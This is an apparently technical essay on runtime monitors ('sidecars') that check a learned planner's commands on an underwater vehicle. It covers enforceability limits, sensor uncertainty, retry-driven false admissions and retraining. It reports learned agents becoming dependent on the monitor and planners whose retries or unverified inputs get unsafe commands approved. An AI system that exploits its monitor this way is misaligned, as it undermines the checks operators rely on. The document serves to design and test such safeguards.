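- P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning σ such that στ is outside P for every τ.
- P is a liveness property if every finite run σ has some continuation τ such that στ is in P.

Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor that can only halt a program can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor can base its decisions only on what the program has done so far in the current run. If it let a run break the rule in the hope of a later correction, the program might end first. It therefore has to halt the run at the first violation, even if the run would have complied in the end. Under the rule "eventually report", a vehicle does not comply until it has reported, so the monitor would have to halt it at the start.

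The sidecar can enforce bans that depend on past actions. Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a certain file. The monitor only has to track whether the program has read the file. On a UUV, the sidecar could block the open acoustic link once the vehicle has recorded sonar images of a secret cable.

Enforcing a stricter safety property also enforces any weaker one that it implies. For example, a sidecar that keeps the vehicle at least 500 metres from the cable area also keeps it out of the area. However, the sidecar will then refuse some actions that the weaker property allows, and in the extreme case it will permit nothing.

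Some rules are neither safety nor liveness properties, because they depend on how a run compares with other possible runs. Suppose the cable's position is secret and an adversary is tracking the vehicle. If the sidecar makes the vehicle detour around the cable, the detour reveals roughly where the cable is. Whether the track reveals anything depends on what the vehicle would have done if the cable had been elsewhere, and a monitor cannot determine that from one voyage. Schneider notes that in such cases monitors can only enforce a stricter rule. For example, the vehicle might have to follow a public shipping lane for the whole voyage, so that its track would be the same wherever the cable was.

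### Monitors that insert and suppress actions

Besides halting the planner, the sidecar can withhold one route, accept the next and start a fallback itself. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied monitors with these powers, which they call edit automata, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005). They require a monitor to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the rule (no false admissions), and transparent, meaning that it does not interfere with runs that already comply (no false refusals).

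Edit automata can enforce every safety property that a halting monitor can, and some liveness properties too. They do this by holding back a program's actions until the whole sequence complies, then releasing them together. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that must eventually write an audit record if it does anything at all. The vehicle in Fasano and Silva's example places sensors on the seabed, and its owner might want a record of each one's position. The sidecar could hold back the command to release a sensor until the vehicle has stored the sensor's position.

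The method fails when a run may never reach a point where it fully complies with the rule. Suppose the vehicle must eventually collect every sensor it places. It places A and B, collects A, places C, collects B, places D, and so on. Each sensor is eventually collected, but at least one is always still on the seabed, so a monitor waiting for full compliance would wait forever. Ligatti and colleagues prove this limit with a program that opens and closes resources in a similar pattern. A different rule could forbid the vehicle to place a sensor while another is still out. This is a safety property, so the sidecar can enforce it by refusing the second placement. At most one sensor would then be uncollected at any time.

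The sidecar can hold a survey route for a few seconds while checking it, but it usually cannot hold a steering correction. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the program to receive a reply, and then decide whether the email should have gone out. A vehicle likewise cannot pretend to turn, and a turn made ten minutes late takes it somewhere else. *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (2016) therefore studies monitors that may alter each input or output immediately but cannot delay it, remove it, or undo it once released.

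### Deadlines

"Report within six hours" is easier to check than "report eventually", because a vehicle that is still silent after six hours has broken the rule. The deadline turns the rule into a safety property. But Schneider showed that a monitor may be unable to enforce a safety property that includes a deadline in clock time, because halting a program does not stop time.

Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), turned this observation into a general test. They divide actions into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent, and observable ones, such as clock ticks and equipment failures, which it can only detect. A monitor can enforce a safety property only if every violation results from a controllable action.

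In their examples, a monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" because it can block the login, even though it cannot prevent the failure. It cannot enforce "every request must lead to a delivery within three time units" because a clock tick breaks that rule, and the monitor cannot prevent the tick.

A sidecar that can only refuse commands has the same problem with the six-hour report. If the vehicle is still silent after five hours and 59 minutes, refusing its next route will not produce a report. The sidecar can enforce the deadline only if it can make the vehicle surface and transmit. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024), a paper on enforcing data protection law, likewise bases enforceability on which events the monitor can cause and which it can suppress. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) shows that an unenforceable rule can become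 enforceable when the monitor gains more power over a single action.

The sidecar also has to act early enough. The ascent in the earlier example takes 400 seconds, and finding a satellite and transmitting takes another ten minutes, so the vehicle must start by five hours and 43 minutes. If it first has to spend 50 minutes leaving a shipping lane, it must start by four hours and 53 minutes.

Even then, the sidecar cannot guarantee that anyone receives the message, because the antenna may be broken or an adversary may jam the signal. A more realistic rule is "surface and transmit within six hours", but it still rules out long routes under ice.

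Basin and colleagues prove that software can decide whether a monitor can enforce a rule, provided that engineers write the rule in a simple enough language and list the actions the monitor can control. The calculation can become impractically large for complicated rules, and for some richer languages no program can decide every case. Engineers could still run the test on short rules before the voyage and reword any that fail.

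### Currents, failures and other vessels

Fasano and Silva define negative requirements as what a system must not do "under any conditions". No sidecar can enforce such a ban on entering an area, because the vehicle can enter without a command from the planner. For example, if a tidal current of 2.5 m/s is pushing a vehicle with a top speed of 2 m/s towards the boundary, the vehicle will drift towards it at 0.5 m/s even at full power against the current, covering 500 metres in about 17 minutes.

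The sidecar can prevent this only by acting earlier, while the vehicle can still escape. For example, it might refuse routes through a strait when the tide tables predict a current above 1.5 m/s. The guarantee then becomes "the vehicle will not enter the area if the current stays below 1.5 m/s". Engineers should write that condition next to the rule, and the sidecar should check it against the current the vehicle measures. If the current reaches 1.2 m/s and is still rising, the vehicle can leave while it is still faster than the water.

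Equipment failures need the same treatment as the failure in Basin and colleagues' login rule. Checking commands cannot stop a rudder from jamming, so "the rudder shall not jam near a cable" is a requirement for the rudder's manufacturer. The sidecar can enforce a rule about the response, such as a ban on narrow channels after the vehicle detects a steering fault. It can also keep the vehicle far enough from the cable that a jammed rudder would not immediately cause an accident.

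Other vessels are harder to allow for because their crews can change course at any time. In *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026) designed a monitor that can suppress, delay or insert driving commands, and applied it to a car that must stay more than ten metres behind the car in front. The faulty cruise control issues a command to accelerate after one second, when the gap is still slightly too small, and the monitor delays the command by 0.29 seconds. The monitor later inserts a command to stop accelerating, suppresses another command to accelerate, and inserts a command to slow down after 10.67 seconds. Without the monitor, the gap falls below ten metres.

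The example assumes that the car in front keeps a constant speed of 50 km/h. The distances in the paper imply that the following car is travelling at about 19.4 m/s, about 70 metres behind, when the monitor slows it down. If the car in front crashed and stopped instantly at that moment, the following car would need about 63 metres to stop, even at its maximum braking of 3 m/s². It would stop about seven metres from the car in front, which would break the rule.

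Most ships are faster than a UUV, so the sidecar cannot guarantee that the vehicle will always stay 500 metres from every vessel. A ship approaching at 10 m/s covers 500 metres in 50 seconds, while a UUV at 2 m/s covers only 100 metres in that time. The sidecar can refuse routes that would bring the vehicle within 500 metres of a ship if all ships keep their present course and speed. A depth rule depends less on what other vessels do, since a vehicle that stays well below the deepest hull cannot collide with a surface ship.

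### When the sensors cannot settle the question

The theory so far assumes that the monitor receives accurate information about each event. In practice, the vehicle could be in one of two places where its sensors would give almost the same readings, and a route might be safe from one and forbidden from the other. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit for this case:

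**α + β + δ ≥ 1**

- α is the false-admission risk, the highest acceptable probability that the sidecar approves something forbidden in the dangerous situation.
- β is the lost usefulness, the probability that it fails to approve the route in the safe situation.
- δ is the distinguishability of the two situations. It is 0 if they produce the same readings equally often and 1 if no reading could come from both.

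Suppose the vehicle is either 800 metres from the cable area, where its proposed route is safe, or 100 metres away, where the same route crosses the boundary. If α is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, then β must be at least 0.94, so the sidecar would refuse the safe route at least 94% of the time.

The sidecar's decision depends only on its readings and perhaps a random number, so its probability of approving the route can differ between the dangerous and safe situations by at most δ, here 5%. If it approves the route at most 1% of the time in the dangerous situation, it can approve it at most 1% + 5% = 6% of the time in the safe one. Better software cannot raise this limit, which applies to any program using the same readings.

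More measurements can help if they carry new information. For example, the sidecar might compare the measured water depth with the chart. If the depths at the two places differ by ten centimetres and the measurement error has a standard deviation of one metre, a formula in the preprint gives an upper limit on δ of 0.05 for one measurement and 0.5 for 100 independent measurements. With 100 measurements, the sidecar could therefore approve the safe route at most 51% of the time. If the seabed is flat, no number of depth measurements will help. Repeating a measurement also does not correct an error in the chart.

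The preprint is a draft and contains no experiments, but the theorem does not depend on any. Wan and colleagues credit control theorists of the 1980s with the basic idea that a controller cannot respond differently to situations it cannot tell apart. Their own addition is a numerical limit for situations the controller can partly tell apart.

They also describe ways to operate safely without resolving the uncertainty. Engineers may be able to rule out the dangerous situation in advance, for example because the vehicle could not have travelled that far since it left the pier. Alternatively, the sidecar can approve only routes that are safe from every position the vehicle might be in. If no such route exists, the vehicle has to use its fallback.

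### The 600-metre corridor

Suppose the planner proposes a route through a corridor 600 metres wide between two restricted areas. After 100 km, the vehicle's position estimate may be wrong by up to 500 metres to either side, as in the earlier margin calculation.

A safe route would need 500 metres of clearance on each side, because the vehicle could be that far to the left or right of its estimated position. The corridor would therefore have to be at least 1,000 metres wide, even without room for stopping, but it is only 600. On the centre line, which appears to be the best route, the vehicle could still be 200 metres inside the area on either side. Moving the planned line 100 metres to the left would reduce the possible intrusion on the right to 100 metres but increase it on the left to 300.

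The sidecar therefore cannot certify any path through the corridor, even though the centre line might be safe from the vehicle's true position. It should refuse the route at the entrance, while the vehicle still has open water where it can surface for a satellite fix. If the position error after the fix were 20 metres, the corridor would leave plenty of room.

The sidecar must also account for the corridor's length before it lets the vehicle enter. If the corridor is 20 km long and the error grows by 0.5% of the distance travelled, the error increases by 100 metres on the way through, so the vehicle must enter with an error below 200 metres to keep it below 300 metres at the far end. If the sidecar waited until the error reached 300 metres inside the corridor, it could no longer certify a retreat either.

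An owner might instead accept some risk. If 500 metres is three standard deviations of a normally distributed error, a vehicle that follows the estimated centre line has about a 7% chance of entering one of the areas. If 500 metres is one standard deviation, the chance is about 55%. Someone with authority over the restricted areas would have to accept the risk, since it weakens the original prohibition.

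Long voyages without satellite fixes make this problem much worse. Executive Gov, a trade publication, reports that a US defence project requires UUVs to travel more than 1,000 nautical miles in waters where GPS is unavailable. At 0.5% drift, the error after 1,000 nautical miles would be about 9.3 km, so a corridor would have to be more than 18 km wide to allow for error on either side. The vehicle would need a much better navigation system or another way to fix its position, such as recognising features on the seabed.

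### Learned classifiers

The sidecar can't enforce a rule about protected vessels, such as hospital ships, from position alone. Something on board, probably a learned classifier, has to identify the vessel from sonar or camera data. Even if the sidecar applies the rule perfectly, it will make every mistake that the classifier makes.

For example, a vehicle might meet 1,000 vessels, 20 of them protected. A classifier that correctly classifies 95% of each group would miss one protected vessel and mistakenly flag 49 of the other 980. If the planner proposed a forbidden action near the missed vessel, the sidecar would allow the action. Engineers can lower the classifier's threshold so that it misses fewer protected vessels, but it would then flag more ordinary ones.

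The theorem of Wan and colleagues limits classifiers too. If a hospital ship and a cargo ship sound almost alike, training can't make a classifier reliably tell them apart by sound. An adversary who imitates a protected vessel, or makes one look hostile, is deliberately reducing δ. The 95% also holds only for vessels and sea conditions like those in the test, and engineers have to measure it again whenever they retrain the classifier.

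The safest alternative is a rule that does not require identification. An unarmed survey vehicle could treat every vessel as protected and plan its routes well away from all of them. The sidecar would still depend on the sensors to detect each vessel, but detecting a ship is usually easier than identifying it.

If the planner already has a classifier, the sidecar can safely become stricter when that classifier reports a protected vessel. But it can't safely drop a restriction when the classifier reports an unprotected one, because a faulty planner could then switch off the rule. Wan and colleagues similarly warn against skipping a check whenever the planner reports high confidence.

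### Shared sensors

An error in a shared sensor can mislead the planner and the sidecar in the same way. Suppose the navigation system is wrong by 400 metres. The planner chooses a route that appears to pass 600 metres from a restricted area, and the sidecar confirms the distance, but the vehicle passes at 200 metres. The sidecar's approval adds no evidence that the position is right, because both programs used the same position estimate.

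Schneider's theory requires the monitor's inputs to be correct and complete, which the system's designers must ensure. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, a monitor for software agents. Its guarantee that forbidden actions cannot run likewise holds only if the monitor sees every action and observes events faithfully. A software agent's requests are already digital, so a monitor can usually read them exactly. A UUV must estimate its position, and the estimate can be wrong even when the software works correctly.

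Giving the sidecar its own navigation sensor helps if that sensor and the autonomy's sensor fail for different reasons. Suppose each gives a dangerously wrong position on one voyage in 100. If the failures are independent, both are wrong on one voyage in 10,000. If a tenth of the failures affect both, for example because both compasses are near the same electric motor, both are wrong on about one voyage in 1,000. Sensors of different kinds, such as a compass and a sonar that measures depth, are less likely to fail for the same reason.

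If two independent sensors place the vehicle on opposite sides of the restricted area's boundary, the sidecar can detect the disagreement but often cannot tell which position is right. It can approve only routes that are safe from both positions, or start the fallback if there are none.

### Hazards that nobody listed

The sidecar checks only the rules that people have written, and a rule may leave out some of the ways to cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Schneider warns that a ban on sending messages works only if its definition of "send" includes every way to send one, even those deep inside the system. Similarly, a rule that keeps a UUV's route away from a cable would not stop the vehicle from dropping a sensor onto the cable or dragging a tow line across it. To write the rule properly, engineers need a list of everything on the vehicle that could touch the seabed.

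Other hazards have no rule. For example, a retrained planner might route the vehicle one metre above the seabed to save energy. If no earlier planner did this, nobody may have set a minimum height, and the vehicle could damage coral without breaking a rule. To catch such gaps, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, check whether the existing rules still sufficiently constrain a robot's software module before each new version runs. This check depends on someone recognising the new hazard.

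Engineers can reduce the problem by listing what the vehicle may do and having the sidecar refuse everything else. If the vehicle may travel only between five and 50 metres above the seabed, the sidecar refuses the one-metre route even though nobody thought of coral. This approach causes more false refusals, because the list will also omit harmless actions. Someone also has to extend the list for each new kind of mission, and it does not prevent harm caused by permitted actions.

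### Harm from permitted acts

A single sonar pulse near a whale breeding ground may do no harm, but several hundred in a day may drive the whales away. A sidecar that checks each pulse separately would approve all of them. It needs a rule that limits the total, such as "no more than ten pulses an hour within five kilometres of the breeding ground".

The sidecar can enforce a limit of ten pulses per hour by counting pulses and blocking the eleventh. FORGE also checks each proposed action against the history of earlier ones, and its developers report that it blocked violations in four case studies and two real deployments. Its rule language has no built-in concept of time, so the author of an hourly limit must track timestamps by hand. On a UUV, the sidecar also has to save the count where a restart cannot erase it. Otherwise, a sidecar that restarted after nine pulses would permit ten more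 in the same hour.

Sidecars on a fleet of submerged vehicles cannot enforce a shared limit just by counting pulses, because each sidecar counts only its own vehicle's pulses and the vehicles cannot reliably exchange counts under water. If the limit is ten pulses an hour and ten vehicles each make ten, the whales hear 100, but no sidecar has counted more than ten. People ashore would have to divide the limit before launch and give each vehicle one pulse an hour. Some vehicles would probably not use their share, so the fleet would collect less data than the limit allows.

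The sidecar can easily enforce a ban on transmitting after recording a secret cable, but only if someone has realised that the two actions are harmful together. Thirty kinds of permitted action make 435 pairs, and many harms also depend on the order, place or number of actions.

### Rule types and enforceability

"Conditionally" in the table means the sidecar can enforce the rule only while the stated assumptions hold. All the rules also depend on the no-bypass condition and a working sidecar.

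| Type of rule | Example | Information needed | Enforceable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on a command | Never request more than 2 m/s | The command | Yes |
| Order of actions | Store a sensor's position before releasing it | The command, history | Yes |
| Total for one vehicle | No more than ten sonar pulses an hour near a breeding ground | Saved count, clock, position | Conditionally: the position error stays within its stated limit |
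| Total for a fleet | No more than ten pulses an hour from all vehicles | Each vehicle's share, its own count, position | Conditionally: people divide the total before launch and the position error stays within its limit |
| Restricted area | Never enter the cable area | Position and its error, chart, current | Conditionally: the error and current stay within their limits and the chart is right |
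| Obligation with a deadline | Surface and transmit within six hours | Clock, depth, time needed to surface | Conditionally: the sidecar can start the ascent and the surface is accessible |
| Obligation without a deadline | Report eventually | None that shows a violation | Not by refusing commands; needs a deadline |
| Distance from moving vessels | Stay 500 m from every ship | Positions and future movements of ships | Conditionally: the sensors detect the ships, which keep their course and speed |
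| Protected vessels | Never approach a hospital ship | Identity and position of each vessel | Conditionally: only as reliably as the classifier identifies them |
| Legal judgement | Never cause excessive civilian harm | Facts and values that no sensor measures | No; only a cruder substitute |
| Freedom from failures | The rudder never jams | Condition of the equipment | No; only the response to a failure |
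| Secrecy of a location | Never reveal where the cable is | What the vehicle would do on other possible voyages | No; only a stricter substitute |
| Unlisted hazard | None, because nobody wrote a rule | Unknown | No; a list of permitted actions blocks some cases |

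## Can the planner be retrained without repeating the safety argument?

Fasano and Silva require a full reassessment after every planner update, even though a sidecar that stops forbidden commands from any planner should let engineers keep the same safety case after retraining. They expect the sidecar to simplify certification, but new training data could bring back a hazard that the programme had already dealt with. They base the requirement on established safety practice, in which engineers reassess hazard controls whenever a system's functions change.

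Wan and colleagues prove conditions under which a safety argument still holds after the planner changes. A programme that meets these conditions can keep much of its safety case, but it cannot use one common way of checking commands.

### Retries and the false-admission rate

Suppose the sidecar simulates each proposed route 20 times with randomly chosen currents, and approves it if no simulated vehicle enters the restricted area. A route that would enter the area in 14% of currents then passes about 5% of the time. A programme might accept that false-admission rate for a single route. After a refusal, however, the planner sends another route, and the sidecar tests it with 20 new currents. If every route is as bad as the first, the chance that at least one gets through in k attempts is:

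**1 − (1 − α)ᵏ**

Here α is the false-admission rate for one route. If α is 5%, the chance is 40% after 10 attempts and 92% after 50.

Retraining a planner can make the sidecar more likely to admit an unsafe plan, even if the planner is not malicious and the sidecar is unchanged. Many planners generate dozens of candidates and use the first one that passes, and retraining can change how many they try. If every candidate is unsafe and the sidecar has an independent 5% chance of wrongly admitting each one, a planner that stops after two attempts has about a 10% chance of getting an unsafe plan admitted. For a retrained version that tries up to 50 times, the chance is 92%. A false-admission rate measured with one planner may therefore be wrong for the next.

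The figures of 40% and 92% assume that the tests are independent. If every test depends on the same error in the same way, retrying adds no risk. In other cases the risk can grow faster than it does with independent tests, up to k times α. For example, in a corridor between two restricted areas, a position error to one side might cause a bad route near the left-hand area to be approved 5% of the time, and an error to the other side might do the same for a bad route near the right-hand area another 5% of the time. These errors cannot occur together, so a planner that tries both routes has a 10% chance of getting one approved.

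Limiting refusals reduces the problem but does not remove it. With five independent attempts, the chance of at least one false admission is still 23%. To keep that chance at or below 5%, the sidecar would need a false-admission rate of 1% per route for five attempts, or 0.1% for 50. A stricter test also refuses more acceptable routes, which leads to more retries.

### Approving a set of commands

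Wan and colleagues address the problem by controlling the error rate of a whole set of commands. They call a command viable if, from the vehicle's true state, it keeps the vehicle within the rules and leaves the fallback able to take over. The sidecar defines a set of approved commands, and the set fails if even one of them is not viable.

The first theorem is that the highest probability with which any planner can get a non-viable command executed equals the probability that the approved set contains such a command. The proof relies on the vehicle executing only approved commands, so a non-viable command can run only if it is in the set. If the set does contain one, some possible planner will choose it.

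Engineers cannot predict how a retrained planner will behave, so the proof covers the worst possible planner. This includes one that knows the vehicle's true position and can see the approved set, which is more than a real planner would know. The result therefore holds for any number of retries, and even if someone replaces the planner during the voyage.

The sidecar can fix its test for a safe route before the planner proposes anything and then apply that test to each proposal, so it does not have to list every safe route. On the survey voyage, the sidecar might calculate that the vehicle is within 100 metres of its estimated position. It would then approve a route only if the route is safe from every point in that circle and in every current up to 0.25 m/s. If the vehicle is in the circle and the current stays within that limit, every approved route is safe, however many the planner tries.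 If the vehicle is outside the circle, many approved routes may be unsafe, but all because of the same error, whose probability engineers can estimate.

For a whole voyage, Wan and colleagues derive this limit:

**P(violation) ≤ Γ + Σεₜ + η**

- Γ is the probability that the vehicle's true state is outside the calculated region at any time during the voyage.
- εₜ is the probability that check number t approves a set containing a command that is unsafe from somewhere in the region. Σ means the sum over all checks.
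- η is the remaining probability that the design-time argument fails, for instance because the fallback does not work as expected.

If the check uses no random numbers and correctly tests the whole region, every εₜ is zero. With Γ at 1% and η at 0.5%, the risk of a violation is then at most 1.5% per voyage, whether the planner proposes 50 routes or 5,000, and however often engineers have retrained it. The admission test described earlier can meet both conditions if it uses upper limits for position error and current, but a sidecar that scores each route with a learned model or a few random simulations does not.

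Engineers can easily underestimate the region Γ because it has to contain all the uncertain quantities at once, including position, speed and heading. If a sidecar tracks 13 quantities with independent errors and gives each a separate 95% range, all 13 ranges are correct only about 51% of the time. One remedy is to widen each range from 1.96 to about 2.89 standard deviations.

The region must also remain valid for the whole voyage. A sidecar that checks the vehicle every minute for 30 days makes 43,200 checks. If each check has a one-in-a-million chance of error, the chance of at least one error over the voyage can reach 4.3%. Wan and colleagues suggest statistical methods that give one guarantee for the whole period instead of adding up the risk from each check.

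Enlarging the region has a cost, because a route then has to be safe from more places, as in the 600-metre corridor.

### The assumptions

The bound depends on the no-bypass condition. If the planner can write directly to the actuators on 2% of occasions, and half of those commands are forbidden, then on 1% of occasions the vehicle takes a forbidden action that the sidecar never checked. A retrained planner might issue forbidden commands much more often, so no fixed limit would hold for all versions.

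The fallback must work from every state that approved commands can lead to, including states that no earlier planner reached. For example, the old planner may always have surveyed in straight lines, so every test of the retreat began from a straight course. If the new planner flies tight spirals, the vehicle might begin its retreat mid-turn. The safety case still holds only if the original analysis of the fallback covered retreats that begin this way.

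The admission check also must not rely on unverified information from the planner. For example, if the sidecar accepts the planner's estimate of the battery charge each route will use, a retrained planner that underestimates energy use can get an unsafe route approved. The sidecar should calculate the energy use itself. It may use the planner's information only to make the check stricter, as with the planner's vessel classifier.

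The navigation error can also depend on the planner, though less obviously. Engineers might measure a drift of 0.5% of distance travelled during trials with the old planner. If the new planner travels higher above the seabed, the sonar that measures the vehicle's speed may lose contact with the bottom more often, and the drift may be worse. Wan and colleagues require the error limit to hold for every planner, and warn that calibrating on one system's normal behaviour does not ensure this. A programme could repeat the navigation trials, or have the sidecar refuse any height, speed or turn rate outside the range already tested.

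The theorem also assumes a single gate. Suppose the sidecar checks routes while a separate safety program checks the release of sensors onto the seabed. The sidecar might approve a turn and the other program might approve a release, each safe alone, but together the two commands could drop the sensor on a cable. Engineers would have to combine the two checks or extend the proof.

Wan and colleagues do not show how to calculate which commands are viable. Viability depends on the vehicle model, the chart and the rules, and even a perfect proof of separation would not correct a mistake in any of them.

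### Training with the monitor active

Engineers have to decide whether the sidecar should be active while they train the planner in simulation. If it is, the planner may learn to rely on it. For example, a planner might head straight for a boundary because in training the sidecar always stopped the vehicle in time.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tested how often this happens. They trained 880 programs, called agents, using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to increase a numerical reward. There were 88 training arrangements, each repeated with ten random seeds. The agents had to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. In the docking tasks, the monitor enforced speed limits, including one that tightened as the spacecraft approached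 its target.

After training, each agent attempted its task 100 times with the monitor and 100 times without it. The table gives average success rates for one training algorithm, PPO, and a monitor that simulates its backup controller, one of the methods available to the sidecar.

| Task | Penalty in training when the monitor intervenes | Success with monitor | Success without monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
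| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking, two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking, two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking, three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking, three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes come to depend on the monitor. Agents trained in the same way except for their random seed differed in this respect. Penalizing agents for each intervention made dependence less likely but did not prevent it in the two-dimensional task.

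Agents can depend on a monitor even if their success rate barely drops without it. In a two-dimensional docking task with a different monitor, which used a stored safe set, agents trained without a penalty succeeded 85% of the time when the monitor was on and 83% when it was off. But with it off, they averaged 155 violations per attempt of about 230 steps. Agents trained with the penalty succeeded 89% of the time with the monitor off and averaged 1.2 violations.

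Training worked particularly badly when the data recorded the monitor's corrected actions as if the agent had chosen them. PPO agents trained this way kept the pendulum within its limits for all 200 steps while the monitor was on, but the monitor intervened about 28 times per attempt. Without the monitor, they lasted 65 steps on average. Engineers who retrain a planner on voyage records could make the same mistake if the records contain only the commands the vehicle executed. The records also need to include refused commands, marked as refused.

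Across the whole study, the most consistently successful arrangement was to train without a monitor and penalise each violation. A UUV programme can do this in simulation, where crossing a cable damages nothing. However, the planner would have no experience of refusals and might keep resubmitting a refused route at sea. Engineers could address this by adding a short final stage of training with the sidecar active and a penalty for each refusal, but they would then have to test whether the planner had come to depend on the sidecar.

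*Learning When to Act* (2026) shows a benefit from training with a monitor. Its agents choose both a control action and how long to wait before the next one, with longer waits requiring less communication. Removing the monitor and its penalty shortened the average wait from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 for a pole balanced on a cart, and from 0.281 to 0.222 for a quadcopter. The comparison removed both at once, so it does not show which one helped. In a variant with a fixed waiting time, the monitor intervened on 80.6% of the pendulum's steps, and the system behaved much like a conventional controller. An intervention rate this high can mean that the learned part contributes very little.

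All these experiments used simulated control tasks much simpler than a month-long survey. Hamilton and colleagues also gave their agents complete information about the system's state and left sensor noise to future work. The results justify testing a planner for dependence, but they do not indicate how often a UUV planner would develop it.

Dependence makes any flaw in the sidecar more dangerous, although the theorem still holds because it already allows for the worst planner. Suppose a coding error lets through one forbidden route in 1,000. A planner that proposes two forbidden routes per voyage has about a 0.2% chance of getting one approved. If a dependent planner proposes 200, the chance is about 18%.

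### What to test after an update

Even if the sidecar's proofs still hold, engineers need to test whether the new planner works well with it. Retraining with the same settings can give very different results. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin and colleagues trained a simulated two-armed robot to insert a peg in a hole. Its best success rate was 23.3%, 70.0% or 73.3%, depending only on the random seed. Test results for one version are therefore poor evidence about the next, even if the training method has not changed.

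| Subject of the test | What retraining can change | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Number of forbidden routes, number of acceptable routes that narrowly fail | Compare refusals per simulated voyage with the previous version |
| Mission success | Time and battery lost to refusals and fallbacks | Complete whole missions with the sidecar active |
| Command format | Units, message length, new types of command | Send every type of command through the sidecar and confirm how it interprets each one |
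| Timing | Longer routes, bursts of proposals | Measure the longest check under the new planner's heaviest load |
| Behaviour near limits | Distance the planner keeps from boundaries | Compare the distances in the same scenarios for both versions |
| Navigation | Speed, height and turns that affect position error | Compare the measured error with the limit in the safety case |

Engineers should run the missions twice, once with the sidecar active to measure mission success and refusals, and once with the sidecar only recording its decisions while a simulated vehicle carries out every command. The second run shows what the planner would have done without enforcement. A large difference between the results suggests that the planner depends on the sidecar.

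Timing can change even if the message format does not. If the old planner sent 100 waypoints and the new one sends 1,000, a route takes 2.8 seconds instead of 0.28 to cross the serial link in the earlier example. Simulating the longer route may also take more time. An unfinished check counts as a refusal, so the new planner might fail just because its routes are too long, even if all of them are safe.

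Behaviour near boundaries needs particular attention, because the old planner may have stayed too far from them to expose a mistake in the safety case. Suppose the required margin after 20 km is 154.5 metres, based on a navigation drift of 0.5%, but the real drift can reach 1%. The old planner usually stayed 400 metres from restricted areas, so the mistake never mattered. The new planner saves energy by passing at 155 metres. The vehicle's position estimate can be wrong by 200 metres, so the vehicle might travel 45 metres inside the area even though the sidecar applied its rules correctly when it approved the route.

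Qin and colleagues suggest two simple tests after finding serious faults in their own shield. The first is to confirm that the shield permits a route already known to be good. Their shield would have failed because they had placed a forbidden zone in the middle of the robot's workspace. The second is to confirm that the shield receives the position the simulator reports. Because of a programming error, theirs had always received the origin instead. A UUV programme could run both tests in minutes before every voyage.

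If an update adds a new kind of action, such as towing a sensor, the existing rules may not cover it. Qin and colleagues' shield had a similar gap. It monitored only one arm of a two-armed robot, and 3,973 violations remained, compared with 6,099 without the shield.

### What 3,000 clean runs establish

Simulation can also provide evidence about forbidden actions, but it takes many runs to support a strong claim. If the true violation rate is p, the probability of seeing no violation in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit on p with 95% confidence:

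**p ≈ 3 / n**

With 3,000 runs and no violations, the upper limit on the violation rate is about 0.1% per run. If each run represents one voyage, a fleet making 200 voyages a year could still have one violation every five years. To lower the limit to one in 100,000 runs, engineers would need about 300,000 runs without a violation.

The limit applies only to the kinds of scenario that the runs sampled. If none of the 3,000 simulated voyages has a current above 0.5 m/s, the runs provide no evidence about a tidal strait with a current of 2 m/s. The runs also have to be independent. Repeating 100 routes 30 times each, with slightly different currents, may provide little more evidence than 100 independent runs, which would put the limit at about 3%. And if the simulator models the vehicle's turns incorrectly, more runs will repeat the same mistake.

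Choosing among several versions of a planner, like choosing among several routes, can favor one that looks safer than it is. A planner that causes violations in 0.1% of runs has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a violation. If engineers train ten such planners and test each this way, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass. They should therefore use one set of scenarios to choose a version and a new set for the final test.

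At ten minutes per simulated voyage, 3,000 runs take about three weeks on one computer or five hours on 100. Fasano and Silva, citing defence acquisition guidance, expect programmes to plan and fund retraining and recertification as recurring tasks. Once a programme has automated the tests, most of the remaining work may be investigating failures and updating the scenarios.

If its assumptions hold, the proof covers planners and routes that nobody has tested. Test runs can reveal that an assumption is false, and they measure how well the vehicle performs. A programme that keeps the proof can reasonably use fewer runs after a routine update than it would need if the safety case depended on the planner.

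### Admitting and withdrawing a new version

Even a planner that passes its tests ashore may perform badly at sea, so a programme needs a procedure for introducing it and for returning to the old one. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin and colleagues propose four compatibility checks for a new version of a robot's software module:

- Interface: the rest of the system can still call the module correctly.
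- Policy: the existing rules still constrain it sufficiently.
- Behaviour: its actions have not changed in an undesirable way.
- Recovery: the fallback, safe abort and return to the old version still work.

A module that passes the first checks is tested in an isolated environment. It then enters shadow deployment, where it runs alongside the active version without controlling the robot. If the system activates the new version, it keeps monitoring that version and can restore the old one.

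Qin and colleagues tested the procedure on a simulated robot arm, with six rounds of upgrades and 15 random seeds. When the system installed every new version immediately, the robot completed 72.9% of its tasks, but the rate of unsafe activations reached 60% by the last round. With the checks, the robot completed 67.4% of its tasks with no unsafe activations. Shadow deployment revealed 40% of the faulty upgrades that the isolated tests had missed.

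A UUV could carry the new planner in shadow mode for a voyage. The old planner would steer while the new one received the same sensor data and proposed its own routes, and the sidecar would record which of those routes it would have refused. Shadow mode uses extra battery and processor time. It also cannot show what would happen if the vehicle followed the new routes, because the old planner soon takes the vehicle to places the new one would not have chosen. The new planner would therefore still have to control the vehicle on a short voyage in open water afterward.

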